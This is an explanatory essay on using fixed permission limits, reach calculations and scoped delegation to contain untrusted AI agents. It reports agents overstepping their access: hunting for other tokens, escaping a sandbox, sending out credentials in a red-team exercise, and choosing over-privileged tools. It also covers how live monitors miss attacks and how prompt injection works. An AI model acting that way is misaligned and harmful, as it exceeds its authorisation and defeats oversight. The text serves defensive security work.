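# Fixed permission limits as a layer of control over untrusted AI models

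## Untrusted models, permissions and the checks around them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can run commands, edit files and send messages. Suppose an agent maintains a company's software and takes 1,000 actions a day. It can read the company's code, write to a branch (a separate working copy of the code), merge a branch into the main version that customers use, read the customer database, and send data outside the company. Most of its actions are routine, such as opening a file, running a test or correcting a line. But a few could each do serious harm, by merging flawed code into the version every customer uses or sending the customer database outside the company.

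The company can guard against this in two ways. It can decide, before the agent starts, which of those five things the agent can do, or it can leave the access in place and judge the agent's actions as they come. The company can also combine the two, and much of the engineering is deciding how much to rely on each.

A company treats a model as untrusted when the people who design the safeguards do not assume that the model will behave well. The company can do this even if it expects the model to behave well nearly all the time. AI control, a branch of AI safety research, tests safeguards on the assumption that the model may try to defeat them.

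### Permissions and permission limits

A permission is a right to perform one kind of action on one resource. The notion comes from ordinary computer security: Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial of 1975, illustrate it with permission to read as against permission to write. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, write a permission as a pair of an operation and a resource, which is convenient because an agent's access then becomes a set. The maintenance agent holds

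P = {(read, code), (write, branch), (merge, main version), (read, customer database), (send, outside addresses)}.

A permission limit is a bound on that set which someone fixes before a task starts and which the model cannot change while it works. For a day of fixing failing tests, the company might set the limit at

L = {(read, code), (write, branch)}.

The reference monitor, the component that every action must pass through, then refuses any request to merge, query the database or send data, because the request's pair is not in L.

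A permission limit must be one the model cannot change. An instruction telling an agent never to touch the customer database is not a permission limit, since it works only if the model follows it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) makes the same distinction between training, which shapes what a model is disposed to do, and external guardrails, which restrict what it is able to do.

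An agent's reach is everything it can bring about by combining its permissions, including through other agents and tools. Reach can go well beyond the list of permissions because, as *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out, permissions that look harmless individually can create a risk together. The blast radius is the most damage a component can cause if it misbehaves within its reach. Cutting the maintenance agent's permissions from P to L shrinks its blast radius from a leaked customer database to a spoiled branch that someone can delete, as long as no other system runs the code in that branch.

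### Live checks

In a live check, a program, a model or a person judges a particular action before or after it runs. The simplest kind is a prompt that asks the user for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this by default for commands and file changes, and users accept 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier makes these decisions instead. The classifier is a model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether to block the next call.

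Trusted monitoring means that a model or person the company trusts judges the untrusted model's actions. Resampling means asking the untrusted model for the same step again and using the extra answers to decide what to run. Close human review is the scarcest resource, and the audit budget is the number of actions that reviewers can examine closely in a given period. If the company's reviewers have time for 20 a day, the maintenance agent's other 980 actions go ahead with only automated checks or none.

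All of these checks estimate whether an action is harmful, and they can be wrong in two ways. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that a check lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags. In Anthropic's own tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones.

A permission limit removes an action whatever the model intends, so it doesn't rely on an estimate of that intent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes supervising what an agent does from supervising what it is able to do, and notes that any probabilistic defence has a miss rate above zero. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a check that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, which leaves an attacker the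 remaining 1% to exploit.

A check that misses only 1% of harmful actions can still let one through if the model keeps trying. If the check misses each harmful action with probability m, and its misses are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. With m at 0.01 and n at 100, that chance is 63%. A stopping rule lowers it by limiting the number of attempts. Auto mode stops the agent and calls in the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and 20 attempts at the same miss rate give 18%. If the fixed limit excludes the permission the action needs, the chance is zero for any n, as long as the reference monitor works and the model has no other route to the same result.

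Fixed limits provide this certainty, but they are crude. A limit that rules out merging blocks good merges as well as bad ones. Once the company allows merging, the limit does not protect against a flawed merge. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concede that their own system has the same weakness, since a fixed rule can block a tool call but cannot assess what a permitted message means to whoever reads it. Catching that kind of harm requires a live check, even though such checks are imperfect.

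### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four reasons why an agent might act dangerously.

- **Overeagerness.** The agent understands what the user wants and takes more initiative than the user would approve. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens.
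- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges the blast radius. It takes a shared resource for a test copy, say, or somebody else's branch for its own.
- **Injected instructions.** Someone has planted instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them in place of the user's. The usual name is prompt injection.
- **Misalignment.** The model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in early 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluated every model for it.

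The maintenance agent might send customer records outside the company for several reasons. It might post a sample to an online debugging service to get a bug fixed sooner, or mistake the live database for a test copy with invented names. A comment in a downloaded library might contain an instruction to upload the records. The agent might also leak them deliberately to serve a goal of its own.

These are quite different problems for a live check. The post to the debugging service contains no hostile instruction to detect, and it does serve the user's goal. It is wrong because nobody agreed to it, and consent is hard to infer from a conversation. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user's words authorised the action.

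Injection can be just as hard to spot when it comes through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that read like routine setup work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that a classifier that looks to the user's intent had nothing anomalous to catch, because the user had typed the request. Blocking the outgoing connection would have prevented the theft, as would a file boundary that kept the credentials out of the agent's reach.

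The limit does not include (send, outside addresses), so the maintenance agent's request fails in all four cases, and nobody has to work out why the agent made it. Anthropic writes that "In all four cases, the defense is to block the action." This remark is about a classifier, which blocks only what it recognises, and it applies even more strongly to a limit. Noyan (2026) makes the same argument about credentials in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, writing that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however it reasons and however good it is at evasion.

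The cause still matters to the people who build the enforcement. An agent that made an honest mistake will probably accept the refusal. An overeager or misaligned one may look for another way to the same end, and Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code) to finish a task. So the limit works the same way against all four causes only if the enforcement can withstand the most persistent agent.

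### Where least privilege comes from

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its job needs. It grew out of work in the 1960s, when several people's programs first had to share one computer without interfering with one another. In 1966 Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT proposed that each computation should run inside a "sphere of protection", which they specified with a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and indicated whether the computation could read, write to or execute it. The set L above is a list of this kind. Saltzer and Schroeder later defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket which proves that whoever presents it may access the object it names.

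Jerome Saltzer stated the principle of least privilege in a 1974 paper on Multics, an early time-sharing system he had worked on. His 1975 tutorial with Michael Schroeder included it among eight design principles and applied it to every program and user. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that investigators looking into possible misuse of a privilege need to examine only the programs that hold it, so granting it to fewer programs reduces the cost of an audit.

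Organizations have rarely limited permissions to what their holders need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. Much of that excess has done no harm, because the people and programs that held it never used it. Excess permissions are more worrying when the holder is an AI agent, which might use them. Noyan points out that classical capability systems trusted the holder to protect its own credentials and to pass on reduced versions when delegating work. Noyan argues that a language model should not get that trust, so the decision about which credentials it may hold has to be made outside the model.

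### Why agents strain the principle

Least privilege requires someone to know which permissions a task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a developer builds a phone app for a fixed set of tasks and can declare its permissions when the user installs it, and that an analyst can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no fixed code to inspect because it works out the steps as it goes, starting from a request in plain language. An agent told to comment on one issue in a software tracker needs write access to one text box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions.

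Developers tend to grant agents broad permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says the appeal of an agent's flexibility tempts them to hand over broad tools and credentials at the start. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub with a common type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access, but summarising the open issues of one repository takes only two read-only tools. Agents also do not reliably pick the narrower tool. In a test of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, six of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases where a less privileged one would have been enough.

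Agents are also hard to oversee because they can act at superhuman speed and scale, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes. Even the maintenance agent's 1,000 actions a day would take one reviewer more than 33 hours to check at two minutes each. An agent with too much access may therefore do harm before anyone looks, whereas a human employee with too much access works slowly enough that colleagues have some chance of noticing.

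Organisations tolerate employees having more access than they need partly because those who abuse it can lose their jobs or go to prison. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, finds it unclear how fines or prison could deter agents that do not, by default, value money or freedom. Parkinson and colleagues likewise argue from an engineering perspective that an agent does not fear audits, so its limits need to be enforced. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from four other countries, warns more generally that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents.

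Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested deterrence in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on a Grok model. An agent could punch, intimidate, steal or commit arson by calling a tool. In one study, the agents could report crimes from anywhere, and a proven report led to a sanction against the offender. In half of the cases where a sanctioned agent offended again, it did so within an hour of game time. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. When a fixed rule blocked all use of the crime tools, the agents made 124 attempts over eight runs and committed no crimes.

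The result on prevention follows almost directly from the set-up, since a refused tool call cannot become a crime. The result on deterrence is weaker than it looks, because the study used one model, the main offender's profile told it to create conflict, and the researchers had designed the enforcement system themselves. By their own rough arithmetic, intimidation also still brought a net gain. Each act gained 80 points of influence, while the expected penalty was about 69 because so few crimes were reported. A human weighing the same odds might have carried on too. Still, a company that cannot say what penalty would deter its agent has good reason to rely on refusing tool calls. Refusal also has a gap. In a run that capped intimidation without banning it, the agents moved on to punching once they had used up the cap.

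## Working out what a set of permissions lets a model reach

The limit L allows the maintenance agent only to read the code and write to a branch. This is harmless as long as no other system runs the code in the branch, but many companies have a test server that automatically runs each new branch to check whether the change breaks anything. To know what L really allows, the company has to trace what other programs do with the agent's output.

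### Computing reach step by step

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each agent or program, a column for each resource, and the rights in the cells. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, call this an access matrix. Suppose the company's matrix looks like this, where the live service is the set of servers that run the main version for customers:

| | Code | Branches | Main version | Customer database | Outside addresses |
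|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance agent | read | write | | | |
| Test server | | run | | read | |
| Release agent | | read | merge | | |
| Live service | | | run | read | send |

Nothing in the top row is worrying. The next step is to add what each tool can do with its own rights. The test server has a password for the customer database because some tests need realistic records, so any code the agent puts in a branch runs with access to that database. A user's approval of a tool call can fall short in the same way, and *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) examines whether that approval covers the further effects that the tool's implementation triggers.

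The next step after tools is to account for other agents. The maintenance agent can get code merged without messaging the release agent, because the release agent merges any branch that passes its tests and the maintenance agent can write code that passes. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* treats one agent as able to influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It counts every message channel as running both ways, because a sub-agent's answer can contain instructions for the agent that gave it the work. An agent's reach then includes every action of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

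This is deliberately an upper bound on what the model can reach. The release agent might well refuse a bad merge, but the calculation assumes it won't, so that the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

The company can write all this down as if-then rules:

- write to a branch → run code on the test server
- run code on the test server → read the customer database
- write to a branch + run code on the test server → merge into the main version
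- merge into the main version → read the customer database, send data outside
- read the customer database + send data outside → leak customer data

It then applies the rules repeatedly, starting from L, until a round adds nothing.

| Round | What becomes reachable |
|---|---|
| Start | read the code, write to a branch |
| 1 | run code on the test server |
| 2 | read the customer database, merge into the main version |
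| 3 | send data outside |
| 4 | leak customer data |
| 5 | nothing new |

So two modest permissions let the model reach everything in the original set P, and the leak as well. Taking the database password off the test server doesn't prevent the leak, because merged code can read the database from the live service. If the release agent can't merge on its own, its code can still read the database but has no way to send the data out.

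That conclusion is only as reliable as the table. Test servers often download software libraries, and a connection that can fetch a library can usually carry data out too. If the table omits that connection, the computed reach is too small, and the calculation won't reveal the error.

Working out the final set of capabilities takes little computation. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, calls this set a closure and proves that it contains exactly what the rules make reachable. An efficient program counts each rule's missing conditions, lowers the count as conditions are met, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. For n capabilities and m rules with at most k conditions each, the running time grows in proportion to n + mk. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, translates the rules into Datalog, a simple logic language for databases. Existing Datalog methods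 can update the result when one permission or rule changes, without starting over. The chain of rules that led to a leak also shows which links the company could cut.

### Harmless permissions that are dangerous together

The maintenance agent might have a good reason to read the customer database, such as reproducing a bug that affects one customer. It might also have a good reason to send data outside, such as reporting a fault to a library's developers. Each permission is acceptable on its own, but together they would let the agent leak customer data.

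Splitting the permissions to read and to send between two agents doesn't prevent a leak if the agents can work together. Neither agent can leak anything alone, but the pair can. This is the core of Spera's proof that a system made of safe parts is not necessarily safe. A company that reviews its agents one at a time would approve both. A diagram with arrows between single permissions would not show the danger either, because an arrow from "read" to "leak" would mean that reading alone is enough.

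Spera concedes that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades, and the proof needs only three items and one rule. The more informative result is that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks had a step that required several earlier ones together. Those were ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't measure danger, but it suggests that a method limited to single arrows would misdescribe a large share of what agents do.

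Looking for bad combinations of permissions by hand quickly becomes impractical. With 15 permissions there are 105 pairs and 455 triples. The GitHub assistant, with about 40 tools, has 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance recommends software that analyses permissions together.

Adding a permission never shrinks reach, so any subset of a safe set is also safe. A company could therefore check any proposed set instantly if it had a list of the smallest dangerous sets, those that become safe when any one permission is removed. Spera states that deciding whether a given set belongs on this list is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is known. This looks like a mistake, because s + 1 quick calculations are enough to test a set of s permissions, one for the reach of the whole set and one for the reach of each set with one permission left out.

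Listing every smallest dangerous set of permissions can be infeasible. If a harm needs ten ingredients, and each can come from either of two permissions of its own, the 20 permissions give 1,024 such sets. But a company that has already decided which permissions to grant needs to run the analysis only once, to check whether those permissions let the model reach any harm on the company's list.

### The confused deputy

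The test server in the example is a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its rights for them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the name with the story of a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it the right to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler for debugging output and gave the billing file as the destination. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the right to write to that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

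Hardy rejects the idea of having the compiler check file names, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the operators and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using for a particular write. Hardy's solution is for the user to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

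The rules in the reach calculation depend on whose rights the test server uses to run code. If the server ran each branch with only the rights of the branch's author, the calculation would no longer include the rule that a model able to run code there can also read the database.

AI agents are riskier deputies than compilers. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) describe an agent with a user's credential as a deputy "whose judgment is generated", and point out that each sub-agent it delegates to is another deputy. Since an agent has no fixed code to inspect, the cautious assumption is that anyone who can write text it will read can use all of its permissions.

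### Meta's Rule of Two

A company that has not drawn up its table can begin with a coarser test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sorts what an agent can do under three properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of three capabilities: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing state or communicating externally. If it needs all three, it should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. In Meta's example, an email assistant reads spam, can see the whole inbox and can send messages, so a spam email could instruct it to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders,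 keeping private data away from it, or restricting whom it can write to. An agent can also change which two capabilities it has during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently give up outside communication before it opens internal files.

The rule replaces 455 triples with one, but it works only if the developer assigns the letters according to reach. The maintenance agent has no right under L to send anything outside, yet the calculation showed a route by which it could.

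The rule is also designed for prompt injection, which makes it too permissive for an untrusted model. Meta's own examples include a coding agent that sees only filtered, trustworthy data and can change production systems without supervision. That agent has B and C, so if it is overeager, mistaken or misaligned, it can leak private data without any hostile input. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges and calls it a supplement to least privilege. A company that does not trust the model itself should treat A as always present and allow only one of B and C without supervision. That is very strict if taken literally, because C covers both editing a branch and emailing a stranger. The company would need finer categories, so it may as well draw up the table.

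### A question no algorithm can settle in general

The calculation above works because the lists of agents, tools and rules are fixed. Harrison and colleagues studied systems in which commands can also create users and files, and grant and delete rights. They asked whether a particular right could ever leak, meaning that some sequence of commands would add it to a cell of the table that lacked it. They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

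The proof uses access rights to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each user in the table represents one cell of the tape and owns the user for the next cell, which keeps the cells in order. A user's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's state. Commands add and delete rights to imitate the machine's moves, and create a new user when the machine needs more tape. One chosen right appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can determine whether an arbitrary right will leak.

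In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2006) found two errors in the original paper, neither of them in this proof. They also showed that the more natural question of whether a particular user can obtain a particular right to a particular file is undecidable too.

Several restricted kinds of system escape the result:

- **One change per command.** An algorithm exists if every command makes only a single change to the table. But then no command can both create a file and record who owns it, and Harrison and colleagues themselves thought such systems unrealistic.
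- **Nothing new.** If commands cannot create users or files, the question is decidable. It is complete for polynomial space, so in the worst case the computation is probably too slow to be of use.
- **The take-grant model.** In this model, users pass rights along by taking and granting them under a few fixed rules. Jones, Lipton and Snyder showed in 1976 that a system of this kind is decidable in time proportional to its size, as the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts. The price is that nobody can allow a user to pass on some rights and not others.

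Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* lists the question as undecidable even when rights can be added but never deleted.

A company can still prove that its own system is safe, as Harrison and colleagues pointed out, but this result gives it a reason to build a system simple enough to analyse. The maintenance example is easy to analyse because nothing in it creates new agents or new kinds of access. If agents could start other agents and choose their rights, or issue new credentials as they worked, the company might have no general method for working out what they could reach. It can avoid this by fixing the list of agents in advance, or by letting agents give any helpers they create only the rights they already have themselves.

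### Scopes that narrow with each delegation

When an agent delegates a task, the sub-agent's permissions are not narrowed by default. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a case in which an orchestrator, the agent that divides up a task, gives a sub-agent only a partial description of what the user wanted. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. A sub-agent whose only job is to summarise a document may have permission to change it.

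Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes that software outside the model should compute what each agent in the chain may do. Each agent gets a scope with four parts, S = (R, A, D, X):

- R is the set of resources it may use.
- A is the set of action types it may perform, such as reading or sending externally.
- D is the set of data classifications it may handle, such as internal or confidential.
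- X is the set of pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session.

Two scopes combine as follows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A sub-agent's scope combines its parent's scope with the scope for its role. The combined scope permits only what both scopes permit and forbids every pair that either forbids. Suppose the parent may use the code, the branches and the customer database, and the role allows the code, the branches and outside addresses. The sub-agent gets only the code and the branches. It cannot contact outside addresses because its parent could not.

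The notation is coarser than a list of permissions. If R contains code and branches, and A contains reading and writing, the scope also allows writing directly to the code, which L does not permit. Muruaga's design can rule this out with an optional map in the task declaration that ties each action type to particular resources.

The set X contains pairs of actions that the agent may not combine. Muruaga proves that if every forbidden outcome requires both actions in at least one of these pairs, no sequence of permitted actions can produce any of those outcomes. Any sequence that did would include both actions of a pair in X, but the reference monitor would have refused the later action because it already had the earlier one on record. The monitor must handle requests one at a time, because otherwise two sub-agents could each perform one action of a pair at the same moment. For harms that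 take three or more steps, the system can also forbid ordered sequences, such as reading, then writing, then sending internally.

The protection depends on X, the set of forbidden action sequences, being complete. To write X, people group the tools into action types, list the outcomes to forbid, find the shortest sequence that produces each one, and check how much of the list their restrictions cover. The work is manageable, since three to nine pairs and at most eight longer sequences were enough in each area Muruaga tested. But the coverage score compares X with a list the same people wrote, so it can reach 100% while a harm nobody thought of remains possible. In Muruaga's tests, removing one pair from X raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks from 0% to 39.9%.

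The guarantee also lapses where a company may need it most. If the declared task explicitly calls for both actions in a banned pair, the system can lift that ban for the session. The rule against both reading customer records and emailing people outside the company therefore gives no protection when the agent's job is to do both.

### Can blast radius grow along a chain?

Each chain of agents also has a budget with six ceilings. They cover the depth of delegation, cumulative blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost. For blast radius, every resource r has a damage score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. An agent p has a ceiling β_max(p), and β_used(p) is the amount already spent. Muruaga defines the agent's maximal blast radius as the resources in its scope that it can still afford:

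BR(p) = {r in R(p) : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_used(p)}

This is a set of resources, whereas blast radius usually means an amount of damage. The theorem is that a sub-agent's set never contains anything outside its parent's. The resources in the sub-agent's scope are a subset of those in its parent's, because scopes combine by intersection. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than its parent's and the amount already used is no lower, so it has no more left to use. Any resource within its remaining allowance is therefore within its parent's too. The same argument applies at each further step of the chain.

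In Muruaga's illustrative scoring, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared document 0.40, a customer record 0.72, an external email 0.78 and the production database 0.88. Suppose all five are in scope and a parent agent with a ceiling of 1.0 has used 0.2. The 0.8 it has left is enough for any one of them except the production database. By default, a sub-agent's ceiling is 70% of its parent's, so the next agent's ceiling is 0.7. Subtracting the 0.2 already used leaves 0.5, which is enough for only the calendar entry or the document.

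The proof requires the sub-agent's count to start from what its parent has already used. If a parent with a limit of 1.0 had used 0.5, and its sub-agent with a limit of 0.7 started from zero, the sub-agent would have 0.7 left and the parent only 0.5. The sub-agent's count must also include anything the parent uses after delegating, or the parent could end up with less left than the sub-agent.

Agents working side by side can together exceed their parent's limit, even when each chain inherits permissions correctly. In the example, two sub-agents that each start with 0.5 could together spend 1.0, though their parent had only 0.8 left. The theorem compares each agent with its parent, so it doesn't rule this out. Wei and Xiong give the example of two agents that are each allowed one purchase and together make two. They propose that every agent reserve what it needs from one shared total before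 acting, in a single step that no other agent can interrupt.

The damage scores depend on judgement. By default, Muruaga gives a weight of 0.4 to how many people or systems a resource affects, 0.4 to how hard the damage is to reverse, and 0.2 to how sensitive the data are. If a company swaps the last two weights because it cares more about privacy, the customer record rises from 0.72 to 0.78 and the external email falls from 0.78 to 0.68. Under the original weights, an agent with 0.75 left could open the record but not send the email. Under the new weights, the reverse is true. Muruaga writes that the particular values affect only how tight the bound is, but they also determine which resources an agent can use. The theorem holds under either set of weights, so it can't be used to choose between them.

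The theorem also does not cover the influence agents have on each other. Muruaga concludes that if an attacker takes over a sub-agent, its scope and budget bound the damage. This is true of the sub-agent's own actions, but the sub-agent also reports to its parent, which has a wider scope, and may write files that agents elsewhere in the company read. An instruction planted in its report could lead the parent to do something the sub-agent has no permission to do. To find what the whole team can reach, the company still has to run the calculation with the narrowed scopes in the table, including what each agent could get the others to do.

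## Choosing the limits for a task

The reach calculation shows what a set of permissions allows, but not which set the maintenance agent should get for today's task. The agent could misuse any permissions that the task doesn't need, but if the company grants too few, the task fails or the agent stops and asks a person for more.

Granting an agent too many permissions increases the damage it can do, but granting too few can make it fail more often and cost more to run. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents under increasingly strict versions of ordinary company security, such as read-only file systems and restricted network access. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by up to 167.3%. Most of the extra failures came from agents that kept working until they ran out of time or produced a wrong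 answer, so a company would pay for the attempt without getting a usable result.

### Leaving the choice to the agent

The company could grant broad access and rely on the agent to pick the narrowest tool for each step. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 11 models with 544 scenarios, in which six of the models often failed to do this. Each scenario offered three narrow tools and three broad ones, any one of which could do the job. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

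Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 used a broad tool in under 10% of scenarios, while the small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Models used broad tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only five scenarios, but used one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in 35 more after trying two. Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce the use of broad tools. It cut one Qwen model's score on harmful tasks from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark that found substantial over-privilege in ten frontier models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

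*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Six frontier models chose from lists of grants (sets of permissions) that were all sufficient for the task, and in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions they picked one with no unnecessary permissions. But choosing from a list is easier than staying with a narrow tool that keeps failing, and a model's own choice is not a permission limit, however well it chooses.

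### A task may have no single smallest set

The permissions a task needs depend on how the agent goes about it, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out, but least privilege seems to assume that each task has one smallest set. To reproduce a customer's bug, for example, the maintenance agent could read that customer's record or create a fictional one with the same fault. If the company sees only the first plan, it will conclude that the task needs access to the database.

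A task may have more than one smallest set of permissions, even when its steps are fixed. Xu checked the tables Microsoft and Google publish to show which operations each permission authorises. For about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and directory services, there were at least two minimal grants, neither of which contained the other. The rate for Google was 3.2%. For example, an agent can read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with a permission that covers 286 operations, some of which write data, in 10 services, or with a read-only permission that covers 565 operations in 27 services. A company that fears damage to its data should prefer the read-only permission, while one that fears leaks may prefer the other. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates don't show how often working agents meet the problem. The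 proposed remedy, showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, would take little effort.

The task description may also omit the limits entirely. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) examined 143 actions by coding agents that went beyond what the user had authorised. In 132 of them, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything its tools returned, so no method that reads only the request could have recovered it. When the researchers wrote the rules out and reran the tasks, none of the three agents proposed an action that broke them.

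Someone other than the agent therefore has to choose the limits, and may need information that isn't in the task description. The company can do this in four main ways.

| Method | Who sets the limit | Whom or what the company has to trust | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | Administrators, once per role | The administrators | Too broad for most tasks |
| Task classifier | A small model, for each task | The classifier and whoever writes the task description | Leaves out something the task needs |
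| Tool manifest | The tool's developer, perhaps from a model's draft | The developer and the user who fills in the details | Covers every task the tool might do |
| Model-written rules | A language model, for each task or policy | The model, or the person or program that checks its rules | Valid code with the wrong meaning |

### Role ceilings and task classifiers

A role ceiling lists the permissions that anyone in a role may hold. Companies settled on roles because changing an employee's access for every task would take too much work. Noyan argues that agents remove this obstacle, since their tasks arrive as text that software can read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends tying permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity.

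Noyan compared the two approaches on 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments. Each description had a label listing which of 15 permissions the task needed. A language model wrote the labels, and an independent expert review agreed with nearly all of them. The four permissions in the highest risk tier had a weight of 3, eight others had a weight of 2, and the remaining three had a weight of 1. An agent with every permission therefore had a weighted exposure of 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

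Role ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, the classifier alone removed 84.2%, and the two together removed 84.4%. The ceilings added the last 0.2 points by taking away permissions that two tasks needed.

Those two tasks show a weakness in the measure. It counts every permission removed as an improvement, even one the task needed, so a classifier that granted nothing would score 100%. A fairer comparison is with a classifier that makes no mistakes. The real one left an average exposure of 4.89, of which 0.53 was unnecessary, so the tasks needed at least 4.36. A perfect classifier would therefore have removed at most 86%, which leaves little room for improvement on excess permissions.

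The classifier did much worse at granting what tasks needed. It denied at least one necessary permission on 21% of tasks, or 23% with the role ceilings added. Before the experiments, Noyan had committed to a standard for real use that required fewer than 10% of tasks to lose a necessary permission and precision to reach 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needs, averaged over the 15. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that worked from six examples, came closer to the limit on denials, at 11% of tasks, but it granted nearly twice as much excess.

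Noyan blames the remaining errors mainly on permissions that are too coarse. Permission to read the database, which covers both harmless and sensitive records, accounted for 34% of the weighted excess. Splitting that permission should reduce the excess. It is less clear that finer permissions would fix the denials, which were spread almost evenly over 12 permissions. Noyan calculated that leaving decisions about external email to a fixed list would reduce denials only from 21% to 18%.

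The classifier reads the user's task description and doesn't judge the agent's work, so it can be less capable than the agent. The agent also can't influence it once the task is under way. But the classifier will grant too much if someone has tampered with the description, and since all 600 tasks were legitimate, the test doesn't show how easily that happens. The risk is greatest where agents hand tasks to one another, because an untrusted model may write the description that determines another agent's permissions.

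### Thresholds that depend on the damage

For each permission, the classifier gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the task is to need it, and the system grants the permission if the score passes a threshold. Suppose that wrongly granting a permission costs G, wrongly withholding it costs W, and the task needs it with probability p. Granting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)G and withholding has an expected cost of pW, so granting is cheaper when

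p > G / (G + W).

If wrongly granting a permission does as much harm as wrongly withholding it, the permission should be granted when the probability that the task needs it is above 0.5. If wrongly granting it does four times as much harm, the threshold rises to 0.8. Permission to read the customer database should therefore require strong evidence that the task needs it, while a permission that can do little harm needs only weak evidence.

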